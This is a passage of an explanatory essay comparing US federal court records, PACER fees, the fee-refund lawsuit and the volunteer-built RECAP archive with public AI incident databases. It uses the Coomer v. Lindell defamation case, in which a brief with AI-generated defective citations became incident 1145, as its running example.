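# Designing public records of AI harms: lessons from open court records

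## Court files and AI incident databases

AI incident databases are public collections of reports about harm in which an artificial intelligence system played a part, such as a car killing a pedestrian or a facial recognition match leading police to arrest the wrong person. Outsiders run most of them, with few staff and no power to make companies hand anything over, so they work mainly from the news. The United States federal courts keep a much older kind of public record. Each lawsuit leaves a file that the public may read, and since 1988 at least part of those files has been available by computer. People have argued for almost as long about what the files cost, what they leave out and whom they expose, and people who build records of AI harm now face similar disputes.

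One case appears in both court files and the AI Incident Database. In 2022, former Dominion Voting Systems employee Eric Coomer sued MyPillow founder Mike Lindell for defamation. In 2025, Lindell's lawyers filed a brief with nearly thirty defective citations, some to cases that do not exist. The database lists the brief as entry 1145.

### How a lawsuit becomes a file

Coomer began in a Colorado state court by filing a complaint, the document that sets out a plaintiff's allegations and what he wants the court to do. He alleged that Lindell, MyPillow and Lindell's media company Frankspeech had spread a false story that Coomer helped rig the 2020 presidential election. The defendants moved the case to federal court a month later. From then on, each filing from a party and each order from the judge got a number and a date on the docket, the court's list of documents in the case.

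The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) and *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (2026), both by Judge Nina Y. Wang, cite earlier documents by number, so a reader can rebuild the outline of the docket from them.

| Number | Document | Who made it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice moving the case to federal court | Defendants | 5 May 2022 |
| 4 | Complaint | Coomer | 4 April 2022, in state court |
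| 21 | First amended complaint | Coomer | 17 June 2022 |
| 119 | Order refusing to dismiss the case | Judge | 15 March 2023 |
| 171 | Answer to the second amended complaint | Defendants | 21 July 2023 |
| 261 | Order refusing to decide the case without a trial | Judge | 29 August 2024 |
| 309 | Order to explain the defective citations | Judge | 2025 |
| 375, 377, 379 | Verdict forms, one for each defendant | Jury | June 2025 |
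| 383 | Order fining two defence lawyers | Judge | 2025 |
| 413 | Order on the motions made after trial | Judge | 25 March 2026 |

The documents prove different things. Number 4 proves only that Coomer made certain accusations, not whether they were true. The verdict forms show what the jurors decided on each claim. The jurors found Lindell liable for defamation over two statements, and Frankspeech liable for defamation over three and for intentionally causing emotional distress. They cleared MyPillow on every claim. CPR News' *Jury finds MyPillow CEO Mike Lindell defamed former executive* (2025) includes details that the verdict forms lack, such as Lindell's statement on the courthouse steps that the result was a huge victory because the jury had cleared his company. Number 381, which awarded Coomer interest, seems to be the final judgment, but Law & Crime reported that Lindell and Frankspeech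 have asked the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to undo the $2.3 million verdict.

Rule 79, in Justia's copy of the *Rules of Civil Procedure*, requires the clerk of each court to keep a civil docket, number cases consecutively, and enter the papers in chronological order. But an old Federal Judicial Center handbook for clerks attributed most docketing procedures to tradition and to practices that one court had copied from another.

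Lawyers now file through CM/ECF (Case Management/Electronic Case Files), software that each federal court runs for itself. The Colorado court's system went live in November 2004, according to its *Court Details* page. Each page of a filed document is stamped with the case number, document number, date and page count, so a reader can trace a single page of the March 2026 order to document 413 in case 1:22-cv-01129. In the case number, "22" is the year and "cv" means civil. The public reads the same documents through PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records), a website that draws on the courts' CM/ECF systems and charges by the page.

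### Three collections of AI harm

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in 2018 as a spreadsheet, modeled on the records of accidents and near-accidents that airlines and investigators have long pooled. AIID's *Defining an “AI Incident”* credits that pooling with part of an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Sean McGregor, the machine-learning researcher who launched the database, presented its history at a US government workshop in May 2026. The slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), explain why the database uses the word "incident". "Accident" left out intentional harm, "hazard" did not describe an event, and "catastrophe" was too specific. A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, operates the database. Anyone may submit a report, and a human editor reviews it. AIID's *About* page lists two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton, and credits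 Atherton with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous submitters.

According to McGregor's title, the collection held 6,173 reports in May 2026, about four for each incident. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 incident numbers added between May and July, up to 1618, and by September the AI Incident Database's *Welcome* page showed number 1697. Editors retire a number when they merge duplicates, so the highest number somewhat exceeds the true count of incidents.

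The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) since 2023. Software takes articles from Event Registry, a news data service, and groups those that cover the same event. The OECD site lists about 19,051 incidents and hazards, some as recent as mid-November 2026, with a warning that they do not represent the organisation's official views. That is more than ten times AIID's total, but the gap reflects the method at least as much as the amount of harm, because software can process far more news than two editors can.

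The third collection is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent database that Charlie Pownall started in 2019. Like AIID, it accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publishing. Its entries are available as an online spreadsheet. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found 905 incidents in AIAAIC on 5 May 2024, when AIID had 657. Part of the difference is that AIAAIC also includes controversies. For example, it lists OpenAI's collection of YouTube material to train GPT-4, a dispute about ethics and copyright that may or may not be an incident, depending on the definition.

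AIID's definition is broad. An incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system "implicated" in the event. The OECD asks for more. Under its definition the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to a harm of one of these kinds:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
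- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

AIID and the OECD differ first over harm that almost happened. Suppose a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give this as an example of a near harm, which AIID counts as an incident. (If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually does not count, because a built-in safeguard worked.) The OECD's definition of an incident does not cover the event, which is at most a "hazard", the OECD's word for something that could plausibly lead to an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe the same split more widely. They find that most definitions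 written for policy, including the European Union's definition of a "serious incident", are based on harm that has occurred.

The other difference is that AIID's definition includes the word "alleged", so its editors accept an accusation as grounds for an entry. The OECD's definition reads as if the harm were already established. This matters less in practice than it seems to, because AIM works from news stories, which can be wrong about whether the harm took place or whether AI caused it.

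### From a bad brief to entry 1145

On 10 February 2025 Coomer's lawyers filed a motion in limine, a request to settle before trial what the jury may hear. Lindell's lawyers, Christopher Kachouroff and Jennifer DeMaster, filed a brief opposing it on 25 February. Judge Wang noticed errors in the brief's citations and ordered the lawyers to explain them. They admitted that artificial intelligence had produced the errors, but said they had mistakenly filed the wrong draft. After the trial she fined them $3,000 each under Rule 11, which makes lawyers responsible for what they sign.

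Everything so far comes from the court record, but the case reached AIID through the press. KDVR, a Denver television station, ran a story about the judge's order, and other outlets followed, bringing the total to twenty-six articles. The editorial guide describes how such a story becomes an entry. A submitter pastes the article into a form with its title, author, date and full text, and the database stores it as a report. An editor then searches the existing incidents and either adds the article to a matching incident as another report or opens a new incident and gives it a number.

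To qualify, an event must be a specific occurrence and involve harm that would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI system, and at least one source must support the essentials. Atherton and McGregor count invented legal citations once they enter a consequential legal process, such as a court filing, but normally not when a lawyer catches the error in a private draft. The Lindell brief clearly meets these criteria. It is less clear whether it would meet the OECD's, because wasted court time fits none of the OECD's four kinds of harm very well.

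Next the editor writes a short summary, picks a date and fills in who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1145*, which Atherton edited, lists the builder only as "large language model developers". It lists the two lawyers and their firm both as users of the system and among the harmed, along with Lindell, MyPillow and "judicial integrity". The harmed parties do not include the court or Coomer, whose case the brief was meant to weaken, though another editor might well have chosen differently.

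The editor's note on the entry uses a court record to correct reporters' confusion about the timing. One of the attached articles, from The Hill, dates the brief to April. The note gives the date as 25 February and links to a court document as proof. The document is in the RECAP archive, a free collection of documents that PACER users have bought and shared, so readers can check the date without paying. The file name includes 309, the number of the judge's order to explain the citations.

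The entry could make more use of the docket. In its title, the lawyers were "reportedly" sanctioned, although the sanction order is number 383 on the docket. The description also ends with the fines, but the court file continues. In March 2026 Wang found that a later defence brief had presented a ruling by a Kansas trial court as one from the Tenth Circuit. She gave the lawyers until 8 April to explain why they should not face a further $5,000 penalty and a referral to their state bars. She added that the duty to check citations applies whether or not anyone used AI. This second error may not belong in an AI database, since she made no finding that AI caused it.

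### Duty and choice

The file in Coomer's case is a by-product of a legal duty, and nobody created it to inform the public. The parties filed documents to win, the judge wrote orders because she had to rule, and the clerk entered each one because Rule 79 requires it. The file therefore includes dull and embarrassing filings, and Lindell's lawyers could not keep their bad brief out of it. The entries are also numbered, so a reader who sees 308 and 310 knows to ask about 309.

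An incident database has no court process to generate its records. US airlines must by law report accidents and incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, as the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* points out, but the AI Incident Database (AIID) had to start with incidents notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. Two researchers supplied the first links. An assistant took search terms from those links, read the promising results on the first three pages of Google, and added what seemed relevant. The method has matured a great deal since, but it still relies on what other people choose to publish. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the collection probably overrepresents wealthy countries, famous companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and underrepresents harm inside private organisations.

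Entry 1145 illustrates the warning. The brief drew twenty-six articles because the client was a celebrity and the judge's order was public. If the same lawyers had put the same citations into a confidential memo for an unknown client, the client might have suffered more, and the database would almost certainly have no entry for it.

Court files also have a selection problem, because they cover only disputes that somebody takes to court. Coomer's docket is a nearly full account of one quarrel, but it does not show how often Americans defame each other. The clerk can say exactly what the docket is supposed to contain, whereas AIID's editors have no list of all AI harms to compare the collection with, so they cannot tell how complete it is.

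Designers also have to decide how to protect privacy. Court files can be very intimate. The 2024 order in Coomer's case, for example, cites his therapist's testimony. AIID's editors have more freedom over what to publish, and the guide tells them to leave out names that add nothing to the account, such as that of an elderly fraud victim. Verification is harder for them than for a court, which can put witnesses under oath and have a jury decide. AIID publishes allegations without ruling on them, so its readers need some way to tell an accusation from a finding. The courts charge people to read their files, while AIID gives its data away and depends on grants, sponsors, donations and the very few people willing to do the editing.

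## What federal courts charge for their records

Anyone can read the file in Coomer's case for free at a public terminal in the courthouse. Reading it from home costs ten cents a page, rising to twelve on 1 January 2027. Before the courts went online, readers had to travel to the building where the clerk kept the paper file, so the fee is a small barrier by comparison. But because it is charged per page, it can stop someone who wants to compare thousands of lawsuits, even though it hardly affects someone curious about one.

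### The fees since 1990

The Judicial Conference, the group of senior judges that makes policy for the federal courts, approved PACER as an experiment in 1988. The judiciary asked Congress to pay for it. Congress provided no money and told the courts to charge users instead, according to an archived copy of PACER's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Early users dialled in by telephone and paid by the minute. Lissner (2017), in *A Complete Chronology of PACER Fees and Policies*, traced the later changes using the Conference's minutes. Michael Lissner runs Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind the RECAP archive, and wants the fees abolished. Most of the reasons in the table come from *National Veterans Legal Services Program v. United States* (2018), where Judge Ellen Huvelle took them from the same minutes when she ruled on whether the fees were legal.

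| From | Price | Charges waived up to | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1 a minute, or 50 cents for nonprofits | – | Congress gave no money |
| 1995 | 75 cents a minute | – | Fees would bring in more than the service cost |
| 1996 | 60 cents a minute | – | To avoid a continuing surplus |
| 1998 | 7 cents a page | $10 a year, from 2001 | To keep revenue steady as PACER moved to the web |
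| 2005 | 8 cents a page | $10 a year, then $10 a quarter from 2010 | To pay for CM/ECF, the electronic filing system |
| 2012 | 10 cents a page | $15 a quarter, then $30 from 2020 | Spending had exceeded revenue for three years |
| 2027 | 12 cents a page | $40 a quarter | To pay for a new filing system |

The Judicial Conference cut the per-minute price twice in the 1990s because the fees were bringing in too much money, but it has never cut the price per page. By the end of 2006, the judiciary had an unspent balance of $32.2 million. It looked for more things to spend the money on, and that decision led to a lawsuit against it ten years later.

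PACER also charges for searches. The current PACER *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives the example of a search for "johnson, t" that returns two pages of matches and costs 20 cents. A search that finds nothing costs 10 cents, because the notice of no matches counts as a page.

U.S. Courts' *Electronic Public Access Fee Schedule* (2019), in effect since January 2020, limits the charge for any case document, docket sheet or report on a single case to the fee for thirty pages. The Judicial Conference introduced this cap in 2002 because the software did not let users buy part of a document, so a lawyer who needed one page of a 200-page filing had to pay for all 200. The cap does not apply to hearing transcripts or to reports that cover many cases, and PACER lists no maximum for search results. Because the cap is set in pages, it will rise from $3 to $3.60 when the price per page rises from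 10 to 12 cents.

### What two readers would pay

Suppose a citizen wants to follow Coomer's case. She searches by name and gets two pages of matches. The docket sheet has more than four hundred entries, so it probably reaches the thirty-page cap. She then opens ten filings of fifteen pages each. The judge's opinions are free, so she has 182 billable pages. At either price, the total stays under the quarterly waiver and she pays nothing. If she adds a 250-page transcript of one day of the trial, the total exceeds the waiver and she gets a bill.

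Now suppose a researcher needs 10,000 filings, each longer than thirty pages, to study how lawyers argue a certain kind of claim.

| Reader | Billable pages | Now | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen, one case | 182 | $18.20, waived | $21.84, waived |
| Citizen, with one transcript | 432 | $43.20 | $51.84 |
| Researcher, 10,000 long filings | 300,000 | $30,000 | $36,000 |
| Researcher, with a ten-page docket sheet for each | 400,000 | $40,000 | $48,000 |

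The new waiver will help light users a little. The current $30 waiver covers 300 pages a quarter, and the $40 waiver that starts in January will cover 333 at the new price, so a person who reads 320 pages a quarter will no longer get a bill. It will make little difference to the researcher. If she stayed under the current waiver, she could take ten capped filings a quarter and would finish in 250 years. Under the new one, she could take eleven and finish about 22 years sooner.

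She could also ask for an exemption. The schedule allows courts to exempt academic researchers, nonprofits and people who cannot afford the fee. A researcher must show that her project is scholarly and limited in scope, and that she does not intend to post the documents online. She may not share the data without the court's permission, so a colleague who wants to check her results may have to apply for a separate exemption or pay for the same records. The schedule lists members of the media among those courts should not exempt, on the ground that they can pay.

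### The lawsuit over "only to the extent necessary"

In 1990, Congress ordered the Judicial Conference to prescribe "reasonable fees" for electronic access to information and to use them to cover the cost of "providing these services". The E-Government Act of 2002 allowed the fees instead of requiring them, replacing "shall hereafter" with "may, only to the extent necessary". The Senate committee behind the bill wrote that it wanted to encourage the courts to make docket information "freely available to the greatest extent possible". It also observed that PACER users were paying more than the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more copy.

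The price went up anyway. In 2009 Senator Joe Lieberman, who had sponsored the act, wrote to ask whether the courts were obeying it, and the judiciary replied that it spent the fees only on public access. From fiscal 2010 to 2016 it collected more than $920 million. Huvelle's opinion includes the judiciary's accounts of how it spent the money, and the last column of the table shows how the courts eventually ruled.

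| What the fees paid for | 2010–2016 | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| PACER itself | $129.9 million | Lawful |
| CM/ECF | $217.9 million | Lawful in principle |
| Communications networks and security | $229.4 million | Lawful in principle |
| Money for individual courts to spend on PACER and CM/ECF | $74.9 million | Lawful in principle |
| Electronic notices to creditors in bankruptcy cases | $73.3 million | Lawful |
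| Courtroom technology, such as screens for showing evidence | $185 million | Mostly unlawful |
| Online services for jurors | $9.4 million | Unlawful |
| Notices to police about offenders under supervision | $3.7 million | Unlawful |
| A study of sharing the filing system with Mississippi | $0.1 million | Unlawful |

About 14 cents of each dollar in fees went to PACER itself. In April 2016 three nonprofits that had paid the fees, led by the National Veterans Legal Services Program, sued the United States on behalf of everyone who had paid since April 2010. They argued that the law let the courts charge no more than the marginal cost of operating PACER. The government argued that the courts could spend the fees on anything that spread information electronically, a reading that would have made all the spending in the accounts lawful.

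Huvelle rejected both readings in March 2018. She pointed out to the nonprofits that the statute mentions neither PACER nor marginal cost. In 2002 Congress had changed the words about charging fees but not the sentence about which expenses the fees could reimburse, although the courts were already spending fee revenue on CM/ECF. In her view, one paragraph in a committee report could not add a limit that Congress had left out of the law.

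The government pointed out that the appropriations committees in Congress had approved the spending plans year after year. Huvelle gave the approvals little weight, since most were a single line of "no objection". In July 2013 the courts' administrators noticed that they had no approval on file for that year and emailed a Senate committee to ask for one, explaining that the auditors liked to see it. A staff member sent it 45 minutes later. Huvelle also wrote that a committee cannot change what a statute means in any case.

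The district judge held that the fees could pay for services that help give the public access to information on the courts' docketing system. Both sides appealed, and in August 2020 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, agreed that she had "got it just right". *National Veterans Legal Services Program v. United States* (2020) split her test into two requirements: the spending must give the public access, and the access must be to information stored on a federal docketing system. The Mississippi study failed because it concerned a state's documents, the police notices because they went only to the police, and the services for jurors because they had nothing to do with any docket. Most courtroom equipment failed for the same reason as the juror services, but the judges allowed spending on digital audio recorders because the public can download the recordings through PACER.

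The nonprofits' best phrase, "only to the extent necessary", helped them little. The judges complained that it doesn't specify what the fees must be necessary for. They read it as making the fees optional and encouraging restraint, without setting a ceiling. They accepted that the constitutional stakes were high, because people who cannot afford the records cannot monitor the courts. But they did not expect fees at the permitted level to prevent many people from getting the records, and they cited no evidence about users to support that prediction.

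The courts also left open how much of CM/ECF's cost the fees could cover, the question with the most money at stake. CM/ECF handles deadlines, hearings and filing fees as well as documents, so some of its cost may have little to do with public access. The nonprofits raised this point late, and the appeals court let the trial judge decide whether to hear more argument on it. The two sides settled before any court ruled on it.

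The case settled for $125 million. In the March 2024 opinion approving the settlement, *National Veterans Legal Services Program v. United States*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains how a mediator brought the parties to that amount. Users could have won at most about $500 million, and much of that depended on the open question about CM/ECF. The government also argued that users had lost nothing unless they could prove that the courts would have charged less if the courts had not misspent the money.

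At least $100 million goes to people and organisations that paid fees between April 2010 and May 2018, when the unlawful spending stopped. Each gets back up to $350 of what they paid, and those who paid more share the remaining money in proportion to the amount they paid above $350. The three nonprofits had wanted to divide the whole sum in proportion to payments, which would have favoured big law firms. The government wanted to repay small users first, up to a much higher limit. Lawyers' fees and costs took almost all of the other $25 million, and each nonprofit received $10,000. The US Treasury pays the settlement, so none of the money comes from the courts' own budget.

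An objector's appeal delayed the payments. The Federal Circuit upheld the settlement in March 2026, and Mealey's *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing After Upholding PACER Class Settlement* (2026) reported in June that the court had refused to rehear the case. By then the courts were about to announce the next fee increase.

### What PACER costs to run

Critics of the fees usually start from the cost of copying. Spelled out, their argument runs like this:

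1. The courts have to receive, store and organise filings to do their own work, whether or not any outsider reads them.
2. Once a filing is on a server, sending one more copy costs almost nothing, however long the filing is.
3. The price of a public record should not exceed the cost of supplying one more copy.
4. So the price should be close to zero.

Reitman (2026), in *PACER Fees Are Going Up 20%. They Should Be Going Away*, cites an estimate of the cost of storing and delivering everything in PACER, which Lissner and the technologist Thomas Lee gave as expert testimony in the lawsuit. At commercial rates, they put the cost at $227,399.84 a year, or 0.16% of what PACER then collected. Reitman and Lissner both work for Free Law Project, which has campaigned against the fees for years, but their estimate would have to be hundreds of times too low for copying costs to justify ten cents a page.

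The courts would have to bear most of the other costs anyway, since judges could not run their cases without CM/ECF. Some of PACER's costs, though, come from serving people outside the courts. U.S. Courts' *Electronic Public Access Program*, an appendix to the judiciary's budget request for fiscal 2026, reports 371,963 new accounts in 2024 and more than 309,000 calls and emails to the help desk. But part of that work exists only because the courts charge fees. In 1993, the Judicial Conference left one electronic system in the appeals courts free because billing for it would have cost more than the fees would have brought in.

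The disagreement is over the third step, the rule that price should equal the cost of a copy. Economists have a good reason for the rule, because a higher price turns away readers who would have benefited from the record, and turning them away saves the courts almost nothing. But if the price is near zero, someone else has to pay the fixed costs. Aaron Greenspan, a PACER user, objected to the settlement, arguing that the lawful price was zero, and the district court answered that the fees may cover fixed costs too. That ruling settles what the statute allows, but Congress could still choose to pay those costs. PACER's fees equal about 1.6% of the judiciary's 2026 total, which the Congressional Research Service's *Judiciary Budget Request for FY2027* puts at $9.2 billion. The judiciary worries that if it had to ask for that money every year, the filing system would compete for funds with judges'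 staff and other basic services. The critics have a strong case that charging readers is a poor way to finance a system the courts themselves need, but they weaken it when they imply that the system is cheap.

The judiciary announced the 12-cent fee in U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Approves Funding for Case Management and Public Access Modernization* (2026). It said it needs to replace CM/ECF and is hurrying because breaches of the system have raised security concerns. It expects the new system to cost $700 million to $800 million over six years, ending in fiscal 2030. Judge Robert Conrad, who directs the courts' administrative office, called higher fees "a last resort", and the courts say the increase will end after five years. A notice to users on 3 December, U.S. Courts' *PACER Fee Increase Effective January 1, 2027* (2026), confirmed when the increase takes effect.

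The increase will pay for at most about a fifth of the project. PACER brings in about $147 million a year, so if people read as much as before, a price one-fifth higher would add at most $29 million a year, or $147 million over the five years. Most of the rest has to come from the ordinary ten-cent fee and from savings. The courts had $162 million of unspent fees at the end of fiscal 2024, and Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported on the increase under a headline about the courts "running a surplus". But according to the budget appendix, the judiciary is spending that reserve on the new system and expects to have about $15 million left by the end of fiscal 2026.

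Lawmakers and campaigners have quoted costs from a few hundred thousand dollars to $2 billion, and the figures count different things. Several of the figures below come from Courthouse News' *Free PACER* (2026), a report on the Open Courts Act, a bill that would replace the fees with other funding.

| Estimate | Whose | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $227,400 a year | Lee and Lissner, 2017 | Storing the files and sending them out |
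| About $3 million a year | Reason | Operating PACER |
| $10–20 million over about two years, then $5 million a year | Technology experts, in a 2020 letter | Removing the paywall |
| $19.5 million in 2024 | U.S. Courts | Public access services, apart from the filing system |
| $161.7 million in 2024 | U.S. Courts | Everything the fees pay for, including the filing system |
| $700–800 million over six years | U.S. Courts | Building the new system |
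| $2 billion | Opponents of free access, according to the advocacy group Fix the Court | Making PACER free, probably with a new system and years of lost fees |

Most of these figures could be right at the same time. The figures for running PACER alone are harder to reconcile, because $3 million and $19.5 million seem to describe much the same thing. An independent audit might explain the gap. The judiciary recently audited PACER, but according to Fix the Court's *Judiciary Voted in March to Increase Filing Fees* (2026), it has not published the results.

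### Who the price keeps out

About 84% of active users paid nothing in fiscal 2024 because of the waiver. The judiciary often cites this figure, which shows that the price is rarely a problem for someone who looks up a single case. But it doesn't measure how many people stopped reading as they neared $30 or never opened an account. The other 16%, roughly 100,000 accounts, paid almost $148 million in total, or nearly $1,500 each on average.

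Many of those accounts belong to law firms, which often pass the cost on to clients. The Justice Department pays about $5 million a year, according to Reason, so some of the fee revenue comes from the government itself. The fees keep out people who need many records and have nobody to bill, such as a legal aid office that tracks hundreds of evictions, a reporter on a small newspaper, or the researcher with her 10,000 filings. They tend to be the ones asking how the courts treat people in general, a question that takes many records to answer.

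Charging for AI harm records would shut out the same kind of reader, and would probably do more damage. Someone who wants to know about the Lindell brief can read the KDVR story without any database. The AI Incident Database is most useful to people who need many entries at once, for example to find out how often lawyers file invented citations or whether the courts have become stricter about them. If each entry carried a fee, these people would pay almost all of the fees, even with a generous waiver.

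Charging for access to the AI Incident Database would also raise much less money than PACER's fees do. Lawyers have to read the dockets of their own cases, and PACER can charge them because the courts hold the originals. Nobody has to consult the AI Incident Database, and its editors work mostly from material that is already in the news. Volunteers who send in reports might lose interest if they had to pay to see what became of them.

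The argument that fees should be based on the cost of copying applies to both court records and AI incident records, but it does less to solve the AI database's funding problem. Courts would produce their files anyway, whereas someone has to pay an editor to write each incident entry, even if readers get it free.

Exempting academics from fees, as the courts do, would not solve the problem if the database also copied the courts' limits on sharing records. Counts of AI incidents depend heavily on how the person counting sorts the entries, so others would have to take a researcher's count on trust if the researcher could not share the entries behind it.

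## How volunteers built a free copy of the court files

PACER charges for each copy of a court document, but the buyer may usually give the copy away. Federal judges' orders are US government works, which copyright law lets anyone reuse. Volunteers have relied on that rule to build a free archive of federal court files. Carl Malamud bought court decisions in bulk and Aaron Swartz downloaded filings in bulk, but neither method could keep up with new cases. RECAP, a browser extension that has kept going since 2009, collects the copies that lawyers and reporters buy for their own work.

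### Buying decisions and downloading filings

In 2007, Malamud set up Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that puts government documents online. That November it agreed to buy a copy of federal court decisions from Fastcase, a company that sells legal research to lawyers. The deal covered every appeals court decision since 1950 and every Supreme Court decision since 1754, according to the two organizations' announcement, *1.8 million pages of federal case law to become freely available* (2007). Donors, including the trial lawyer David Boies, paid for it. The files came out in February 2008 and amounted to 1,858 printed volumes, according to *1.8 Million Pages of U.S. Case Law Available Now for Developers* (2008), by Creative Commons and Public.Resource.Org.

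Malamud had made a one-time purchase, so he counted on other sites to add new decisions. One of them was AltLaw, a free search site that the law schools at Columbia and the University of Colorado had started in 2007 and that grew to about 716,000 decisions. In November 2009 Google Scholar added court decisions to its free search, and AltLaw's organisers announced that they had achieved their mission. They closed the site on 3 May 2010. Readers probably lost little at the time, but free search then depended more heavily on a company that could drop the feature whenever it liked. Malamud's files were less likely to disappear, because anyone could download them and he was donating copies to the courts and the Government Printing Office.

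The purchase included judges' decisions but almost none of the complaints, motions and evidence behind them. Most of those were in PACER, which charged eight cents a page. In October 2007 the courts and the Government Printing Office began a trial of free PACER access at 17 libraries, for people who were unlikely to visit a courthouse or open an account. Stephen Schultze, an open-government activist, wrote a program to download the filings automatically and planned to send volunteers into the libraries with it on thumb drives.

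Schultze showed the program to Swartz, a programmer and activist, in the summer of 2008. The journalist Timothy B. Lee describes what Swartz did with it in *The inside story of Aaron Swartz's campaign to liberate court filings*. A friend went to a participating library in Sacramento, asked the librarian to log in, and copied the cookie, a small piece of data that PACER had stored in the browser to remember the login. The cookie worked from anywhere, so Swartz could run the program on servers he rented from Amazon, and the friend only had to fetch a new cookie each week. Malamud, who was providing storage, had told Swartz to get permission first. Swartz seemed to agree, then went ahead without telling Malamud.

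The courts recorded how much each library used but never sent a bill. Lee writes that on 29 September administrators noticed the Sacramento library had run up $1.5 million in charges and shut off its account. That is consistent with the FBI's count of more than 18 million pages, which MuckRock reports in *The FBI couldn't figure out how Aaron Swartz did what he did*. At eight cents each, those pages would have cost about $1.44 million.

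Officials suspended the whole trial "pending an evaluation". The Government Printing Office's notice of the suspension, *PACER Access* (2008), is dated 26 September, three days before administrators noticed the bill in Lee's account, so one of the dates may be wrong. According to the Federal Depository Library Program's *Public Access to Court Electronic Records (PACER)*, the official evaluation doubted the trial for a different reason, which was that the people it was meant for had hardly used it. Both problems were real, and the trial's heaviest user had never visited a library. The courts and library groups later started a programme to train PACER users, and the Law Library of Congress became one of its first two hosts in July 2011.

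The FBI opened an inquiry on 6 February 2009 and closed it on 20 April, according to Privacy SOS's *FBI file on Aaron Swartz reveals physical surveillance*. Agents identified Swartz as the owner of the Amazon servers, but prosecutors brought no charges. Malamud believed that the download was probably lawful because neither PACER nor the library had terms that forbade downloading from elsewhere. (Swartz killed himself in 2013 while facing federal charges over a separate mass download of academic articles.)

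Swartz collected 2.7 million documents with a fast program that ran for most of a month. Lee points out that PACER held more than 500 million, so this was about half of one percent of the collection. Swartz guessed it was a quarter, and *The New York Times* estimated a fifth.

### How RECAP works

In August 2009 Schultze, Lee and Harlan Yu, a graduate student at Princeton, released RECAP, which is PACER spelled backwards. Free Law Project now maintains it. Suppose a lawyer wants to read a thirty-page brief:

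1. She installs the extension, logs in to PACER as usual and buys the docket sheet. The extension sends a copy of the docket to the archive.
2. The extension checks which documents on that docket are already in the archive and puts a small icon beside each one. If the brief has an icon, she clicks it and reads the free copy.
3. If it has no icon, she pays PACER $3. The extension uploads a copy of the brief, and the archive adds it to the docket for that case.
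4. The next RECAP user who opens the docket sees the icon. Anyone without the extension can find the brief on CourtListener, Free Law Project's search site.

Once a lawyer has installed the extension, she adds to the archive through her ordinary work for clients, and she saves money whenever another user has already bought a document she needs. Free Law Project's *RECAP Extension* argues, against critics, that this does not dodge PACER's fees, because users pay for every document they take from PACER and the free copies come from another server. The law is less certain for documents written by private lawyers, which may be under copyright. A scholar whom Free Law Project consulted thought that sharing them was fair use, but few courts have ruled on the question.

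A new archive is of little use to its first users, so the founders stocked RECAP with documents from Malamud's collection, including the ones Swartz had downloaded. Free Law Project's *A Million Documents At Your Fingertips* (2009) lists 238,098 documents from the Southern District of New York and 20,530 from the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Eight of the 94 federal trial districts supplied nearly all the documents, so a lawyer in Texas would have seen few icons marking free copies.

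Free Law Project's PACER Drainage project also asked volunteers to download as many pages as they could each quarter within the fee waiver, which was then $15, and give them to RECAP. At ten cents a page, each volunteer could collect 600 pages a year. A thousand volunteers would have needed thirty years to collect as many pages as Swartz downloaded in a month. Lissner (2016) wrote in *Ending our PACER Drainage Initiative and Stopping our Email Lists* that the project never got the uptake it needed. The RECAP extension, which asked volunteers to do much less, has lasted.

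Free Law Project has since added more ways to collect documents and more features for readers. In 2016 it made its whole archive of more than ten million PACER documents searchable for the first time. Readers can ask for an email when something new appears in a case, or when a new filing matches a search for a person or topic. Lawyers can add a special @recap.email address to the addresses where courts send notices about their cases, so that the archive receives each notice too. CourtListener also invites visitors to buy missing documents, which then become free to everyone.

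Software now does much of the collecting. According to Free Law Project's wiki, programs copy the basic facts that PACER provides for free about every new trial-court and bankruptcy case. Each night they also download the free documents that clerks have marked as official opinions. Other programs keep buying or checking for filings in cases that many readers follow.

### What the archive holds

| What is counted | RECAP | PACER |
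|---|---|---|
| Cases | Nearly every federal case that is not sealed | About 60 million |
| Docket entries | Hundreds of millions | No figure |
| Documents | Tens of millions | More than a billion |
| Pages | More than 250 million | No figure |

Free Law Project gives all these figures, but it doesn't say what share of PACER it holds, and nobody else seems to have measured it. Based on the table, the share of documents is below a tenth. The page count gives a second rough estimate. Swartz's documents averaged just under seven pages, and at that length 250 million pages would be about 37 million documents, or less than 4% of PACER. This assumes that today's filings are about as long as his.

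In Free Law Project's *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025), Lissner put the RECAP archive at almost half a billion federal records. Most of those must be docket entries, so the total can't be compared directly with PACER's billion documents. RECAP is close to a full index of federal cases, with the filings themselves attached in a small minority of them.

Filings are in that minority mainly because somebody thought them worth paying to read, so they are far from a random sample. Many journalists use the extension, and Free Law Project describes the documents users contribute as some of the most newsworthy in the country.

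The later additions help popular cases most. When readers set alerts on a case, Free Law Project's programs check it more often, so its record becomes more complete, which probably attracts more readers. An ordinary debt case that interests no outsiders may have only a name, a number and some dates. A researcher who took a thousand briefs from RECAP to study how lawyers argue would mostly learn how they argue in cases with high stakes or well-known parties.

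### Readers who may not share

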